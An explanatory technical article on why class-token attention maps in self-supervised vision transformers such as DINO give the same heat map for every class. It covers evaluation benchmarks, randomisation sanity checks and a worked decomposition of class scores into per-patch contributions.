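# Why self-supervised vision transformers produce attention maps that are not class-sensitive

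## Vision transformers, attention maps and training without labels

A vision transformer is a neural network that cuts a picture into small squares, turns each square into a vector, and mixes those vectors over a dozen or more layers. The mixing step is called attention. For each vector, the network computes weights that determine how much of every other vector to mix in. One particular set of these weights, displayed over the picture as a heat map, is called the attention map. Researchers use these maps to find objects in images and, more contentiously, to explain what a classifier responds to.

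The attention maps drew wide notice with DINO, a method for training a vision transformer on unlabeled images. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) presented DINO maps that trace the main objects in a photograph, although the network was not trained to identify objects. If someone builds a classifier on top of such a network and uses the attention map to find which part of a picture supports the answer "dog", the map gives a neat outline, but it gives the same outline for "cat".

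### From a picture to a row of tokens

In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) applied the transformer, until then used mainly for text, to images with as few changes as possible. They cut an image of H by W pixels into square patches P pixels wide, giving N = HW/P² patches. A 224 by 224 pixel image with 16-pixel patches makes a 14 by 14 grid, or 196 patches.

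Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. A single trainable matrix maps these to a vector of fixed length D, the patch token. The network then adds a position embedding, a learned vector for each place in the grid, because attention by itself ignores order. At the start of training, these embeddings contain no information about which patches are neighbours, so the network has to learn this from data.

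Patch size limits how fine an attention map can be. With 8-pixel patches, the same image yields 784 patch tokens, but the model runs much more slowly. Caron and colleagues measured 180 images a second for a small model on one graphics processor, compared with 1,007 with 16-pixel patches. Some of their best-known attention maps use 8-pixel patches on 480-pixel images, which gives a 60-by-60 grid, much finer than a standard model produces at standard resolution.

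The class token, usually written [CLS], is an extra vector added at the front of the row, which brings the running example to 197 tokens. It doesn't represent any part of the image. It starts out as the same learned vector for every picture and gathers information from the patches as it passes through the layers. The name comes from language models and is misleading for DINO, where the token is, as Caron and colleagues note, "not attached to any label nor supervision". They keep the name for consistency with earlier work. Some newer models also add a few learned vectors, called registers, that don't correspond to any patch. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) uses four.

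In every layer, self-attention lets the tokens exchange information, and then a small two-layer network processes each token separately. Both steps add their result to the token instead of replacing it. The common "Base" model has 12 layers and 86 million parameters, "Large" has 24 layers and 307 million, and the biggest DINOv3 model has 40 layers and 6.7 billion. After the last layer, the standard classifier reads only the class token, so a patch can't affect the decision unless its information reaches that token.

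### Queries, keys, values and the map

The form of attention that these networks use comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*. Three learned matrices turn each token into three shorter vectors. A token's query determines what it matches with, its key determines which queries match it, and its value is the content it passes on. To update the class token, the network takes the dot product of the class token's query with the key of each token i, and converts the results into weights:

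A_i = softmax(q_CLS · k_i / √d)

Here d is the number of components in each query and key vector. The softmax exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials, so the weights are positive and sum to one. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the components of the two vectors are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, and dividing it by √d brings the variance back to 1. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that without this scaling, large scores would push the softmax into a region where its gradients are very small.

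The class token then receives the weighted sum of the value vectors, Σ A_i v_i. Weight and value are separate quantities, so a patch can have a large weight but a value that contributes little to a given decision, or the reverse.

A layer runs this calculation several times in parallel, and each parallel copy, called a head, has its own matrices. The Base model has 12 heads per layer, each with vectors of length 64. The layer joins the heads' outputs and projects them back to full length. Vaswani and colleagues argue that with only one head, averaging would blur together patterns that separate heads can keep apart.

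In the running example, every head of every layer computes a 197 by 197 table of weights, which makes 144 tables for the Base model. "The attention map" shows only a tiny part of these. Brocki, Binda and Chung (2023), in *Class-Discriminative Attention Maps for Vision Transformers*, give the usual definition, which is the weights in the final attention layer, with the class token as the query, averaged over all heads. To draw the map, one takes that row of 197 numbers, drops the class token's weight on itself (and those on any registers), and arranges the remaining 196 in a 14 by 14 grid. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, then enlarge the grid to the size of the photograph by bilinear interpolation, which is why published maps look smoother than the underlying numbers.

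Caron and colleagues often show the heads separately, in different colours. In their examples, different heads of the last layer concentrate on different objects or parts, including a small flag and some partly hidden bushes. Averaging the heads' maps hides these differences. Here, "attention map" means the average unless the text mentions single heads.

*A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps*, a 2026 paper, describes the grid as showing where the class token "looks". The paper's quotation marks are apt because the grid records only the mixing weights at one late step, when each patch token has already absorbed information from the rest of the picture in every earlier layer. The grid also leaves out the values being mixed. Chefer and colleagues call it "myopic" to reduce a head to its attention scores.

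### Three kinds of training

The formula fixes how a network computes its attention weights, but training determines the matrices that produce queries and keys, so two networks of identical design can have very different maps for the same photograph. *Teaching Matters* (Walmer, Suri and colleagues, 2022) sorts the common training methods into three convenient groups.

Training with labels is the oldest method. Dosovitskiy and colleagues attached a classifier to the class token and trained the whole network to predict each image's category, on datasets ranging from ImageNet, with 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, to a private Google collection of 303 million. This training adjusts every matrix in the network, including those for queries and keys, to reduce errors in the class scores. Walmer and colleagues also put CLIP in this group. CLIP learns from images paired with captions, so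 its supervision is looser but still comes from people's descriptions of the pictures.

Discriminative self-supervision uses no labels. It takes several crops of one image, distorts their colours, and trains the network to produce similar outputs for them. The network could meet this objective by producing the same output for every image, and the methods differ mainly in how they prevent this. Contrastive methods such as MoCo also train the network to distinguish matching crops from crops of other images. DINO instead trains a network to match the output of a slowly changing average of its own past versions, with extra steps to keep that output from becoming constant. DINO's objective acts on the class token.

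Masked reconstruction also needs no labels, but it trains the network to fill in missing parts of the picture. The standard example is the masked autoencoder, or MAE, from *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* by He, Chen and colleagues (2021). They hide 75% of the patches at random, 147 of the 196 in the running example, and feed only the other 49 to the transformer. The proportion has to be high because images are so repetitive that a network could fill a few small gaps by copying from neighbouring patches. A smaller second network, the decoder, then predicts the pixels of the hidden patches, and the training error is the mean squared difference between the predicted and true pixels. The decoder is discarded after training. Nothing in this task requires a summary of the whole picture, and Walmer and colleagues describe the class token in such models as only a placeholder.

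The distinction between discriminative training and masked image modelling has since become less clear. Siméoni and colleagues train DINOv3 on a sum of losses, one that compares whole images as DINO does and one that reconstructs the internal vectors of hidden patches. They call this a discriminative strategy, while *Unsupervised Semantic Segmentation Facilitates Model Understanding* (2026) classifies DINOv3 as masked image modelling. Neither label is wrong, but the mixture of losses makes the original DINO a better case for studying how the discriminative objective affects attention.

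### From a backbone to a classifier

A network trained without labels does not output class scores. It is a backbone, which turns images into vectors, and there are three usual ways to build a classifier from it.

The simplest test needs no further training. Caron and colleagues store the backbone's output vector for every labelled training image, find the 20 stored vectors nearest to that of a new image, and predict the new image's class by a weighted vote of their labels. This nearest-neighbour test measures how well the backbone already groups images by class.

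Alternatively, one can add a linear head. If z is the final class token, the score for class c is f_c = w_c · z + b_c, where w_c is a learned vector and b_c a learned number for that class. Training changes only these parameters, and the backbone stays frozen. For a small vision transformer and the 1,000 ImageNet classes, the head adds about 385,000 parameters to the backbone's 21 million. The head is sometimes a little more elaborate. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) puts a head of 2.1 million parameters on the frozen 6.7-billion-parameter DINOv3 to classify X-rays. In either case, the labels do not change the backbone's attention weights for a given picture.

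Fine-tuning also trains the backbone further on the labelled images. This changes the query and key matrices, so the attention map can change too.

How much a linear head or fine-tuning improves accuracy depends on how the model was pretrained. With a small DINO model and 16-pixel patches, Caron and colleagues report ImageNet accuracies of 74.5% for nearest neighbours, 77.0% for a linear head and 81.5% after fine-tuning. With a Large MAE model, He and colleagues get 73.5% from a linear head and 84.9% from fine-tuning, a gain of more than eleven points. At Base size, *ViTAMINS* (2026) lists linear-head accuracies of 78.2% for DINO, 68.0% for MAE and 56.7% for SimMIM, another masked-reconstruction method. Reconstruction seems to leave class information in a form that a linear head cannot easily use. DINO's class token can be used almost as it is, which is a good reason to freeze the backbone,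 and the problem with attention maps is clearest in frozen backbones.

### One picture for every class

When a linear head on a frozen DINO backbone classifies a photograph of a dog beside a cat, it gives "dog" and "cat" separate scores. A user who wants to see the evidence for each score would expect two heat maps, one bright on the dog and one on the cat. But there is only one attention map for both classes, and it may well cover both animals neatly.

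Brocki and colleagues built almost exactly this system, with a head that reached 77.0% on ImageNet, and tried it on a picture of a burger and a hotdog. Several of the explanation methods they compared gave different maps for the two foods, but the attention map was the same for both. They describe it as failing to discriminate between classes "by design". Chefer and colleagues had found the same with a vision transformer trained on labels, so the absence of labels cannot be the whole explanation. When they tested how well various methods explain a chosen class, they left the entries for attention maps blank because an image's attention map is the same whichever class is chosen.

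*In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) still makes this complaint, using a picture of two dogs of different classes. Attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all layers, tends to highlight both dogs even when the classifier has predicted only one of the classes.

The caption to the DINO paper's first set of maps appears to contradict this, saying they show that the model "automatically learns class-specific features". That claim is well supported for the class token, the vector that the classifier uses. A simple vote among neighbours could not reach 74.5% accuracy over a thousand classes if these vectors did not differ by class, and they separate dogs from cats quite well. The claim would be wrong if applied to the maps. DINO's maps match the outlines of objects much better than those of the label-trained models Caron and colleagues compared them with, but an outline only shows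 where an object is, not which class score it raised. The attention weights used to compute the class token give a single map for both dog and cat.

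## What it means for a map to be class-sensitive, and how to test it

A heat map can be "class-specific" in at least three ways, and an explanation method can achieve one without the others. To distinguish them, let M(x, f, c) be the map that a method produces for image x, classifier f and class c.

A method is target-sensitive if the map M changes when only the target class c changes. For a photograph of a dog beside a cat, it produces one map for "dog" and another for "cat". A method that returned random noise would also produce two different maps, so we also require that a patch be bright in the dog map to the degree that it raises the dog score. From here on, "class-sensitive" means target-sensitive in this stricter sense unless stated otherwise.

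A method is head-sensitive if M changes when the classifier head is replaced and the backbone stays the same. For example, the same frozen DINO backbone could support one head that classifies photographs by animal and another that classifies them as indoor or outdoor. The two heads use different information from the same class token, so maps that explain their decisions should differ.

A map is distinctive if it is bright where a patch raises the score f_c of class c more than it raises the score f_d of a similar class d. Such a map explains the difference f_c − f_d.

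With a linear head, target sensitivity and head sensitivity are closely related, because each class has its own weight vector and changing the target from "dog" to "cat" swaps one vector for another. But a method can have one without the other. A separate segmentation program that outlines whichever animal the user names would correctly change its output from dog to cat, but that output would be the same for any classifier, so it explains none of them. A method that always explains the top-scoring class responds to a new head but ignores the user's choice of class.

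The attention map of a frozen backbone has none of the three properties, because neither c nor the head appears in its formula. The map can still outline an object well, meaning that its bright area matches the object's silhouette. It can also be faithful, to the degree that it reflects what drives the model's output. People easily mistake either property for class sensitivity. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) scores faithfulness and sensitivity to the target class separately, as "correctness" and "contrastivity".

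### Three test pictures

A map with no information about classes can do well as an explanation of a class score if the picture has one main object and the map is tested only on that object's class. In a photograph of one dog on a lawn, for example, the attention map outlines the dog, and the dog's patches probably contribute most to the "dog" score. Brocki and colleagues report figures for roughly this situation. On 1,000 random ImageNet photographs, attention maps scored 771 on a measure of faithfulness (explained below), where higher is better. Grad-CAM, a popular method that uses the gradient of the class score, scored 733, and the basic version of the method Brocki and colleagues proposed, class-discriminative attention maps (CDAM), scored 623.

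Many evaluations don't test whether a map changes with the class being explained. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana et al., 2026) compares 13 explanation methods on eight networks, but it always explains the predicted class, so it can't show whether a method would produce the same map for another class. On the standard vision transformer, attention rollout was the most stable method under small changes to the image. That doesn't show that its maps are class-sensitive, since a blank map would be even more stable.

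In the photograph of the dog and the cat, the attention map covers both animals. It is still an excellent outline, but it is partly wrong as an explanation of the "dog" score, because much of the bright area lies on the cat, which adds nothing to that score or counts against it. On photographs with several objects, Brocki and colleagues measured a faithfulness of 393 for attention maps and 632 for CDAM, the reverse of the order they had found on random photographs.

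The last picture shows a single bird, a Blue Grosbeak. *Finer-CAM* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares it with the Grandala, another blue bird that differs mainly in the colour of its wings. Grad-CAM produces nearly identical maps for the two species, both concentrated on the body. Unlike the attention map, Grad-CAM uses the class score, so this is a different problem and may not be a failure at all. The classifier's weight vectors for the two species are similar, and the blue body raises both scores, so the maps correctly show what raises each score. They don't explain why the classifier chose one species over the other, which requires a distinctive map.

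Zhang and colleagues therefore explain the target's score minus a fraction of a similar class's score (0.6 by default), and combine the results for the three most similar classes. They also propose a measure that fits the purpose. They mask the brightest pixels and record the classifier's confidence in the target class, p_c, and in the most similar class, p_d, before and after masking (the starred values):

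RD = (p_c − p_c*) − (p_d − p_d*)

If masking the blue body lowers both confidences equally, RD is zero. On a dataset of 525 bird species, with 5% of pixels masked, explaining the difference gave an RD of 0.192, compared with 0.174 for plain Grad-CAM. On another set of 200 species, RD rose from 0.101 to 0.112. The gains are modest, but the usual deletion score, which follows only the target's confidence, barely changed. It fell from 0.079 to 0.076 on the first dataset (lower is better) and stayed at 0.024 on the second.

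It is hard to establish from real photographs which part of a bird a classifier relies on, so Hesse and colleagues use 50 invented species, each with a unique combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. The birds are computer-rendered, so a wing can be left out without leaving a hole in the picture. The training images also include birds with missing parts, so these pictures resemble ones used in training. To test target sensitivity, they take a picture and choose two other species that each share exactly two parts with the bird shown, with no overlap between the pairs. Suppose one species shares the beak and tail and the other shares the feet and wings. The map for the first species must give more weight to the beak and tail than the map for the second does, and the map for the second must give more weight to the feet and wings. They use only pictures where removing those parts affects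 the two class scores in the corresponding way, so that the test reflects the model's behaviour.

Two identical maps fail both comparisons and score zero on this test, while maps that varied at random would pass about half the time. Hesse and colleagues note that attention rollout cannot produce class-specific explanations, although they count it among the methods that gave strong explanations overall.

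### Why outlines cannot settle the matter

The usual evidence for the quality of DINO-style attention maps comes from segmentation, the task of marking which pixels belong to an object. *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (Nozawa, Lin and Ng, 2026) uses the common method of averaging the last layer's heads, counting every patch above the mean weight as foreground, and comparing the result with masks drawn by people. One of its tests uses 1,449 photographs from the PASCAL VOC dataset, many with objects of several classes, and treats all the annotated objects in a photograph as a single foreground. The score is intersection over union, the area where map and mask overlap divided by the area they cover together. A DINOv2 model scores 58.1%, and a modified training method raises this to 60.7%.

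Suppose the dog and the cat are equally large. A map that covers both animals exactly has an intersection over union of 1 with the pooled foreground, while a perfect map of the evidence for "dog" covers only the dog and gets 0.5. The test therefore gives a class-sensitive method a lower score than one that ignores class. Scoring "dog" against the dog's mask alone would reverse the two results. Pooling is still a sensible choice for what Nozawa and colleagues wanted to measure, which was how well a model finds objects.

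Some localisation tests are also very easy to pass. Nishankar and colleagues first checked whether each map's brightest pixel fell inside a box around the labelled object. The boxes covered 59% of the image on average, so even a random point would usually succeed. Grad-CAM got a perfect score on three of the networks, yet only 51% to 60% of its maps' total brightness fell within the object's exact outline.

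Scoring maps against a separate mask for each class would catch the dog-and-cat error, but it would still test how well a map matches the object's location. If a classifier has learned to recognise dogs partly by the lawns they stand on, a faithful map has to highlight the grass, and it will score lower as a result.

Because finding objects is different from explaining classes, the DINO caption's phrase "class-specific features" fits the class token's vectors but not the maps. Caron and colleagues also averaged these vectors across all validation images in each ImageNet class and plotted the averages in two dimensions. Similar animals were close together, with a cluster of birds, a cluster of dogs, and the terriers off to one side. The maps are not evidence that the network distinguishes classes, because it could produce the same outlines if it had learned only to separate objects from backgrounds.

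*Know Your Attention Maps* (2025) later repeats the phrase as an observation by Caron and colleagues, in a passage on how attention maps give insight into a model's decisions. A reader could easily conclude that the maps themselves differ by class.

### Breaking the model on purpose

A separate test for head sensitivity is to destroy what the network has learned and check whether the map changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the map should change if it explains what the network has learned.

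"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" describes two tests. The parameter test replaces trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compares the new map with the original at each step. A variant randomises one layer at a time and keeps the others intact. The data test shuffles the training labels, trains a new copy of the network until it has memorised more than 95% of them, and compares its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. For example, if a map stays the same when the network is trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses, it did not explain how the scans relate to the correct diagnoses.

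Adebayo and colleagues ran these tests on a large convolutional network for ImageNet and on small networks for pictures of digits and clothes. Randomising the network changed the maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back to the image, gave almost the same maps however much of the network they randomised. Its maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which involves no trained model. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. The shape of a bird was still visible in its maps after several blocks of weights had been randomised, but the pattern of positive and negative values broke down almost at once. Someone judging by eye could have taken these maps for genuine explanations.

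They did not test attention maps, but we can work out what would happen to one on a frozen backbone. Randomising the backbone changes the map. Caron and colleagues measured the overlap between PASCAL VOC objects and thresholded attention maps at 45.9% for a small DINO model and 22.0% for the same network with random weights, so the DINO maps depend heavily on training and are not just edge detectors. But the parameter test starts at the output, and randomising the linear head leaves the attention map unchanged. By comparison, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that with integrated gradients, the rank correlation between old and new maps fell close to zero as soon as the last layer was randomised. The data test gives the same result as the parameter test, because two heads on the same frozen backbone have identical attention maps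 even if one learns from correct labels and the other from shuffled labels.

The choice of which layers to randomise therefore matters a great deal. The attention map depends only on the part of the model that was trained before class labels were introduced. A researcher who randomises the whole network at once will see the map degrade and may wrongly conclude that it depends on the whole model.

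Passing a randomisation test is weak evidence that a map shows what the model sees. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that pure noise scores extremely well. The usual similarity measure contains a covariance term, which is zero for two unrelated noise patterns, so a method that outputs random noise appears highly sensitive to the model. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the cascading test to its own maps and takes the low similarity afterwards as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees, but the test alone is not enough to support that conclusion.

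Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should keep some of its structure when the upper layers are randomised. They write the network as f(x) = g(φ(x)), where φ is the intact lower part and g the randomised upper part. If φ does not respond to a pixel, no choice of g can make the output respond to it, so a faithful map should show no relevance at that pixel before or after randomisation. When they randomised the upper layers of a convolutional network, the surface of a lake and a stretch of grass stayed irrelevant.

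This argument is a partial defence of the attention map. With a frozen backbone, φ is the backbone and g is the head, so faithful maps for different heads should have something in common, because a patch that has no influence on the final class token cannot matter to any head. But two heads can use different patches among those that remain, and a patch they both use can push their outputs in opposite directions. Their maps can therefore reasonably be somewhat similar, but they should not be identical for every possible head.

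### The right class against the wrong class

Brocki and colleagues measured DINO's target sensitivity most directly. They used the classifier from their burger-and-hotdog comparison, a linear head on a small frozen DINO model with 8-pixel patches. They tested on 1,000 ImageNet validation images that contain several objects, according to a later relabelling of the dataset. Some pairs of labels, such as "notebook" and "laptop", refer to the same object, so they filtered these out by using a language model's text embeddings to compare the class names.

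The basic measurement is a fidelity score. The test gradually blurs an image's pixels, starting with those the map ranks as most important, and tracks the score of the target class. A second run starts with the least important pixels. If the map is good, the class score falls quickly in the first run and slowly in the second. Fidelity is the area between the two curves, so a larger number is better, and a map unrelated to the model's output should get about zero.

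To test for class sensitivity, they repeat the procedure with a map for the wrong class. In a picture of a golden retriever and a tench, a kind of fish, they blur pixels in the order given by the tench map while still tracking the golden retriever's score. A class-sensitive method should now do badly. Their measure of class discrimination is the fidelity with the right map minus the fidelity with the wrong map:

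ΔA = A(right class) − A(wrong class)

The table gives their results. The wrong-class column follows by subtraction from the two figures they report.

| Method | How it works, in brief | Fidelity, right class | Fidelity, wrong class | Class discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention map | last-layer weights of the class token | 393 | 393 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | averages pixel gradients over noisy copies of the image | −4 | 7 | −11 |
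| Partial LRP | traces relevance back from the output to the attention heads | 348 | 345 | 3 |
| Relevance propagation | combines attention with its gradients, layer by layer | 643 | 350 | 293 |
| Input × gradient | multiplies each pixel by its gradient | 439 | 6 | 433 |
| Integrated gradients | adds up pixel gradients from a blank image to the real one | 574 | 34 | 540 |
| Grad-CAM | weights late features by the class score's gradient | 643 | −38 | 681 |
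| Integrated CDAM | as integrated gradients, but on last-layer tokens | 669 | −39 | 708 |
| CDAM | multiplies last-layer tokens by the class score's gradient | 632 | −107 | 739 |
| Smooth CDAM | averages CDAM over 50 noisy copies of the tokens | 827 | 4 | 823 |

The attention map has a fidelity of 393, well above zero, because the objects in a photograph matter more to the classifier than the background does. Its class sensitivity is 0 because its fidelity is the same for the wrong class, as the map doesn't distinguish the golden retriever from the tench.

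SmoothGrad also scores near zero on class discrimination, but for a different reason, because its maps barely track the score of any class. Readers need both the class discrimination and fidelity scores to distinguish a map that is useful but not class-sensitive from one that is simply bad.

A method can start from the classifier's output and still give almost the same map for every class, as partial LRP does. Relevance propagation responds to the class, but it keeps more than half of its fidelity when it explains the wrong one. CDAM's fidelity falls below zero for the wrong class, which means that its ranking of the pixels is partly reversed. Brocki and colleagues suggest that evidence for one object often counts as evidence against the other. This reversal is also why CDAM's class discrimination can be larger than its fidelity.

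A second test blurs randomly placed squares and correlates the total importance inside each square with the change in the class score. Class discrimination was 14.6 for CDAM, 9.4 for Grad-CAM, 6.6 for relevance propagation and −0.2 for attention maps. Since the attention map is identical for both classes, its true class discrimination must be zero. The −0.2 presumably comes from the random placement of the squares, and it gives a rough idea of how noisy the measure is.

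The rest of the ranking may be unreliable, because blurring produces pictures unlike any the network saw in training. A class score may fall because the picture looks strange, even if the missing pixels were unimportant. Integrated gradients produced the fastest fall of all the methods when the most important pixels were blurred first, but a mediocre result in the reverse order. Brocki and colleagues caution that a good result in the first order alone may come from such artefacts, so they subtract the result for one order from the result for the other. The birds with removable parts avoid the problem more thoroughly, but the pictures are artificial.

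All the numbers come from a single backbone. For models with other training, including DINOv2, Brocki and colleagues show example maps but no scores on this benchmark. They also designed both the benchmark and CDAM. They do report that relevance propagation beat every version of CDAM on the random ImageNet photographs, with a fidelity of 957. Still, an independent group might have chosen other settings for the competing methods, which can affect the results. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026), an audit of how researchers use the name, describes some papers that apply Grad-CAM to attention maps and others that apply it to the features of the image tokens. Brocki and colleagues take gradients at the output of the last attention layer, whereas Nishankar and colleagues use the normalised input of the last block. The 681 in the table is for one version of Grad-CAM, and the gap between it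 and CDAM's 739 is too small to settle which approach is better.

The difference between the attention maps for two classes would still be zero with another kind of blur, another frozen backbone or another team of researchers, because the map is the same for both classes.

The benchmark tests target sensitivity only between different objects, such as a dog and a fish. A method could score very well on it and still highlight the whole bird for both the Blue Grosbeak and the Grandala.

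## Why one class token gives one map for every class

The attention map's score of exactly zero for class discrimination follows from the order in which the classifier does its calculations, so we can derive it without an experiment. For a vision transformer with a linear head, the argument has four premises:

1. The map depends only on the class token's query and the tokens' keys in the last layer.
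2. Learned matrices produce that query and those keys from the tokens entering the last layer. These tokens depend only on the photograph and the backbone's parameters.
3. The class c first appears in the score f_c = w_c · z + b_c, which the head computes from the finished class token z.
4. The calculation runs in one direction, so nothing in the head can change the attention weights for the photograph.

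It follows that the map is the same for every class and, if the backbone is frozen, for every head.

A picture of a dog and a picture of a cat have different maps because their patches have different keys. Someone who sees only single-object pictures, with the class printed above each map, could easily and wrongly conclude that the class caused the difference.

Fine-tuning can change the map, but it still leaves the model with one map for all classes. The map can differ between classes only if the class enters the calculation before the attention softmax. *PROMPT-CAM* (Chowdhury, Paul and colleagues, 2025) does this by giving each class its own learned token, and it calls the ordinary class token "class-agnostic".

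### What each patch adds to a class score

A simplified last layer shows what the map leaves out. Suppose that it has one attention head and that the class token is just the weighted sum of the patches' value vectors, z = Σ_j a_j v_j, where a_j is the attention weight on patch j. We can also drop the constant b_c, since no patch affects it. The class score is then

f_c = w_c · Σ_j a_j v_j = Σ_j a_j (w_c · v_j)

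The second step distributes the dot product over the sum, which splits the score into one contribution per patch. Each contribution is the product of two numbers. The attention weight a_j is how much of the patch's value vector goes into the class token, and the dot product w_c · v_j is how much that vector raises or lowers the score for class c. The attention map shows only the attention weights, which are the same for every class.

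Take a photograph of a dog and a cat on a sofa by a window, and suppose that it has just four patches:

| Patch | Attention a_j | w_dog · v_j | Contribution to "dog" | w_cat · v_j | Contribution to "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.4 | 5 | 2.0 | −2 | −0.8 |
| Cat | 0.4 | −1 | −0.4 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Sofa | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Window | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 1.7 | | 1.0 |

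The classifier correctly gives "dog" the higher score, 1.7 to 1.0. The attention map is equally bright on the dog and the cat, although the cat patch lowers the dog score. Attention weights can't show that a patch lowers a score, because a softmax produces only positive numbers. The sofa and the window are equally dim in the map, but the sofa adds a little to both scores and the window adds nothing to either.

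To explain why the classifier chose "dog" over "cat", we can subtract the cat contributions from the dog contributions, which gives 2.8, −2.0, −0.1 and 0. These differences add up to 0.7, the gap between the two scores. They form the distinctive map from the previous section, which the attention weights alone don't determine either.

A different head on the same backbone might have the class "indoors", with w_indoors · v_j equal to 0, 0, 6 and 5 for the four patches. The score is then 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, all from the sofa and the window, which together receive a fifth of the attention. The map is still bright on the two animals, although they contribute nothing to the score.

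The single set of weights is also a compromise between classes. Putting all the weight on the dog patch would maximize the dog score, raising it from 1.7 to 5, but would lower the cat score from 1.0 to −2. Maximizing the cat score would require putting all the weight on the cat patch instead. The class token has only one query per head, and every class score depends on the same attention weights.

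In this simplified layer, a patch with almost no attention can't add much to any class's score unless its value vector is very large. So the map is more useful for ruling out patches than for showing what the bright ones contribute.

### The detour

In the example, evidence for "dog" is in the dog patch and evidence for "cat" is in the cat patch. Nothing in the training of an ordinary classifier requires this. Chowdhury and colleagues point out that the formula leaves the network a "detour", a way to classify correctly without meaningful attention weights. Suppose that the earlier layers have copied a summary of the whole photograph into every patch token, so that all the value vectors are the same vector v. The attention weights sum to one, so

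f_c = Σ_j a_j (w_c · v) = w_c · v

If w_dog · v is 3, the dog score is 3 whether the class token attends to the dog, the window or all the patches equally. The classifier would be just as accurate whether the map was a neat outline or random speckle.

In this extreme case, even multiplying the attention weights by w_c · v_j would not produce a useful map. Each patch's contribution would be a_j times a number that depends only on the class, so the "dog" and "cat" maps would have the same spatial pattern as the attention map, up to scale and sign.

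Chowdhury and colleagues say the design permits the detour, but they don't measure how close DINO comes to it. Some of their examples are suggestive. In one, a grosbeak's red breast is barely visible, yet an ordinary linear head classifies the bird correctly, which they attribute to global information such as body shape and background. The correct classification is consistent with the detour, but the head could also succeed by combining local evidence from several patches, such as the beak and the surrounding leaves.

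Their design prevents this by having all classes share one scoring vector w instead of giving each class its own w_c. If every patch had the same value vector, every class would get the same score, so the network has to distinguish classes by where each class's token attends.

### Training with labels does not remove the limit

None of the four premises involves how the backbone was trained, which explains why Chefer and colleagues found the same limit in a label-trained transformer. CaiT is a clear example. Touvron, Cord and colleagues (*Going deeper with Image Transformers*, 2021) trained this model to classify ImageNet photographs.

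Touvron and colleagues argue that passing the class token through every layer alongside the patches uses the same weights for two conflicting purposes, guiding attention between patches and summarising the image for the classifier. In CaiT, the patches first pass through a series of layers without a class token. The class token is then added and gathers information from the patches, typically over two layers, while the patch tokens stay fixed. Its interaction with the patches is easy to inspect because it happens only in these last layers.

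"Going Deeper with Image Transformers" names its "class-attention" layers after the class token. The weights are the softmax of that token's query with the keys of the patches and of the token itself, and no class index appears in the formula. For one image containing a tennis racket and a ball, the single map highlights both. The paper presents this as an example of how the model can focus on two distinct regions. Although every part of this network was trained with labels, the map can't show which region supports which class.

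They draw that map by averaging the heads of the first class-attention layer, which they found most closely related to the object. The second layer seems to attend more to the context or to the image as a whole. A map from the last layer, the usual choice for other models, would therefore look different, but it too would be the same for every class.

CaiT's class-attention also works without labels. In Large models trained by the DINOv2 method, *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports ImageNet accuracy of 84.0% with class-attention and 85.3% with the standard design. Researchers can combine either architecture with either kind of training, and all four combinations use a single class-token query per head for all classes. Labels may well change which parts of a picture the map covers, but with only one query, a head can't produce a separate map for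 each class.

### Several heads and the rest of the layer

A real layer has several attention heads, and one might attend more to the dog while another attends more to the cat. But each head's map is the same for both classes, so choosing one head's map for "dog" and another's for "cat" requires other information, such as the classification head's weights w_c or the user's own knowledge of where the dog is. In CaiT's first class-attention layer, Touvron and colleagues saw heads that attended to the same part of an object and heads that attended to complementary parts, which is useful variety but doesn't assign one head to each class.

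With several heads, the class score is a sum over heads as well as patches:

f_c = Σ_h Σ_j a_j^h (w_c · u_j^h)

Here a_j^h is head h's weight on patch j, and u_j^h is that head's value vector for the patch after projection back to full length. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* derives that the patches' contributions remain separable after the heads are joined and the result is projected. The output is still a sum of one vector per patch, however many heads there are.

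Averaging the heads' attention maps loses information. Suppose two heads give the dog patch weights of 0.7 and 0.1, and the patch's value vectors in those heads count 5 and −3 towards "dog". The patch contributes 0.7 × 5 − 0.1 × 3 = 3.2. Using the average weight of 0.4 for both heads gives 0.4 × (5 − 3) = 0.8, a quarter of the true figure.

The simplified layer also left out three parts. The residual connection adds the class token's previous vector to the result of attention, so the class score gains a term that the last layer's attention weights don't describe. Normalisation rescales the vector, and the small two-layer network then transforms it nonlinearly. All three operate after the last layer has computed its attention weights, so the map is still identical for every class, but the split into patch contributions becomes an approximation.

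There are reasonable ways to handle each part. Once an image has passed through the network, its normalisation amounts to a fixed scaling and shift, and *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition* (2024) uses this to apply the final projection to each part of the sum separately. With normalisation out of the way, we can write the final class token as a sum over the whole network. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) gives it as

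z = z_0 + Σ_l m_l + Σ_l Σ_h Σ_j c_{l,h,j}

where z_0 is the initial class token, m_l is the contribution of the two-layer network in layer l, and c_{l,h,j} is the contribution of token j through head h of layer l. The last layer's attention map concerns only the terms with the highest l, and shows only one factor of each.
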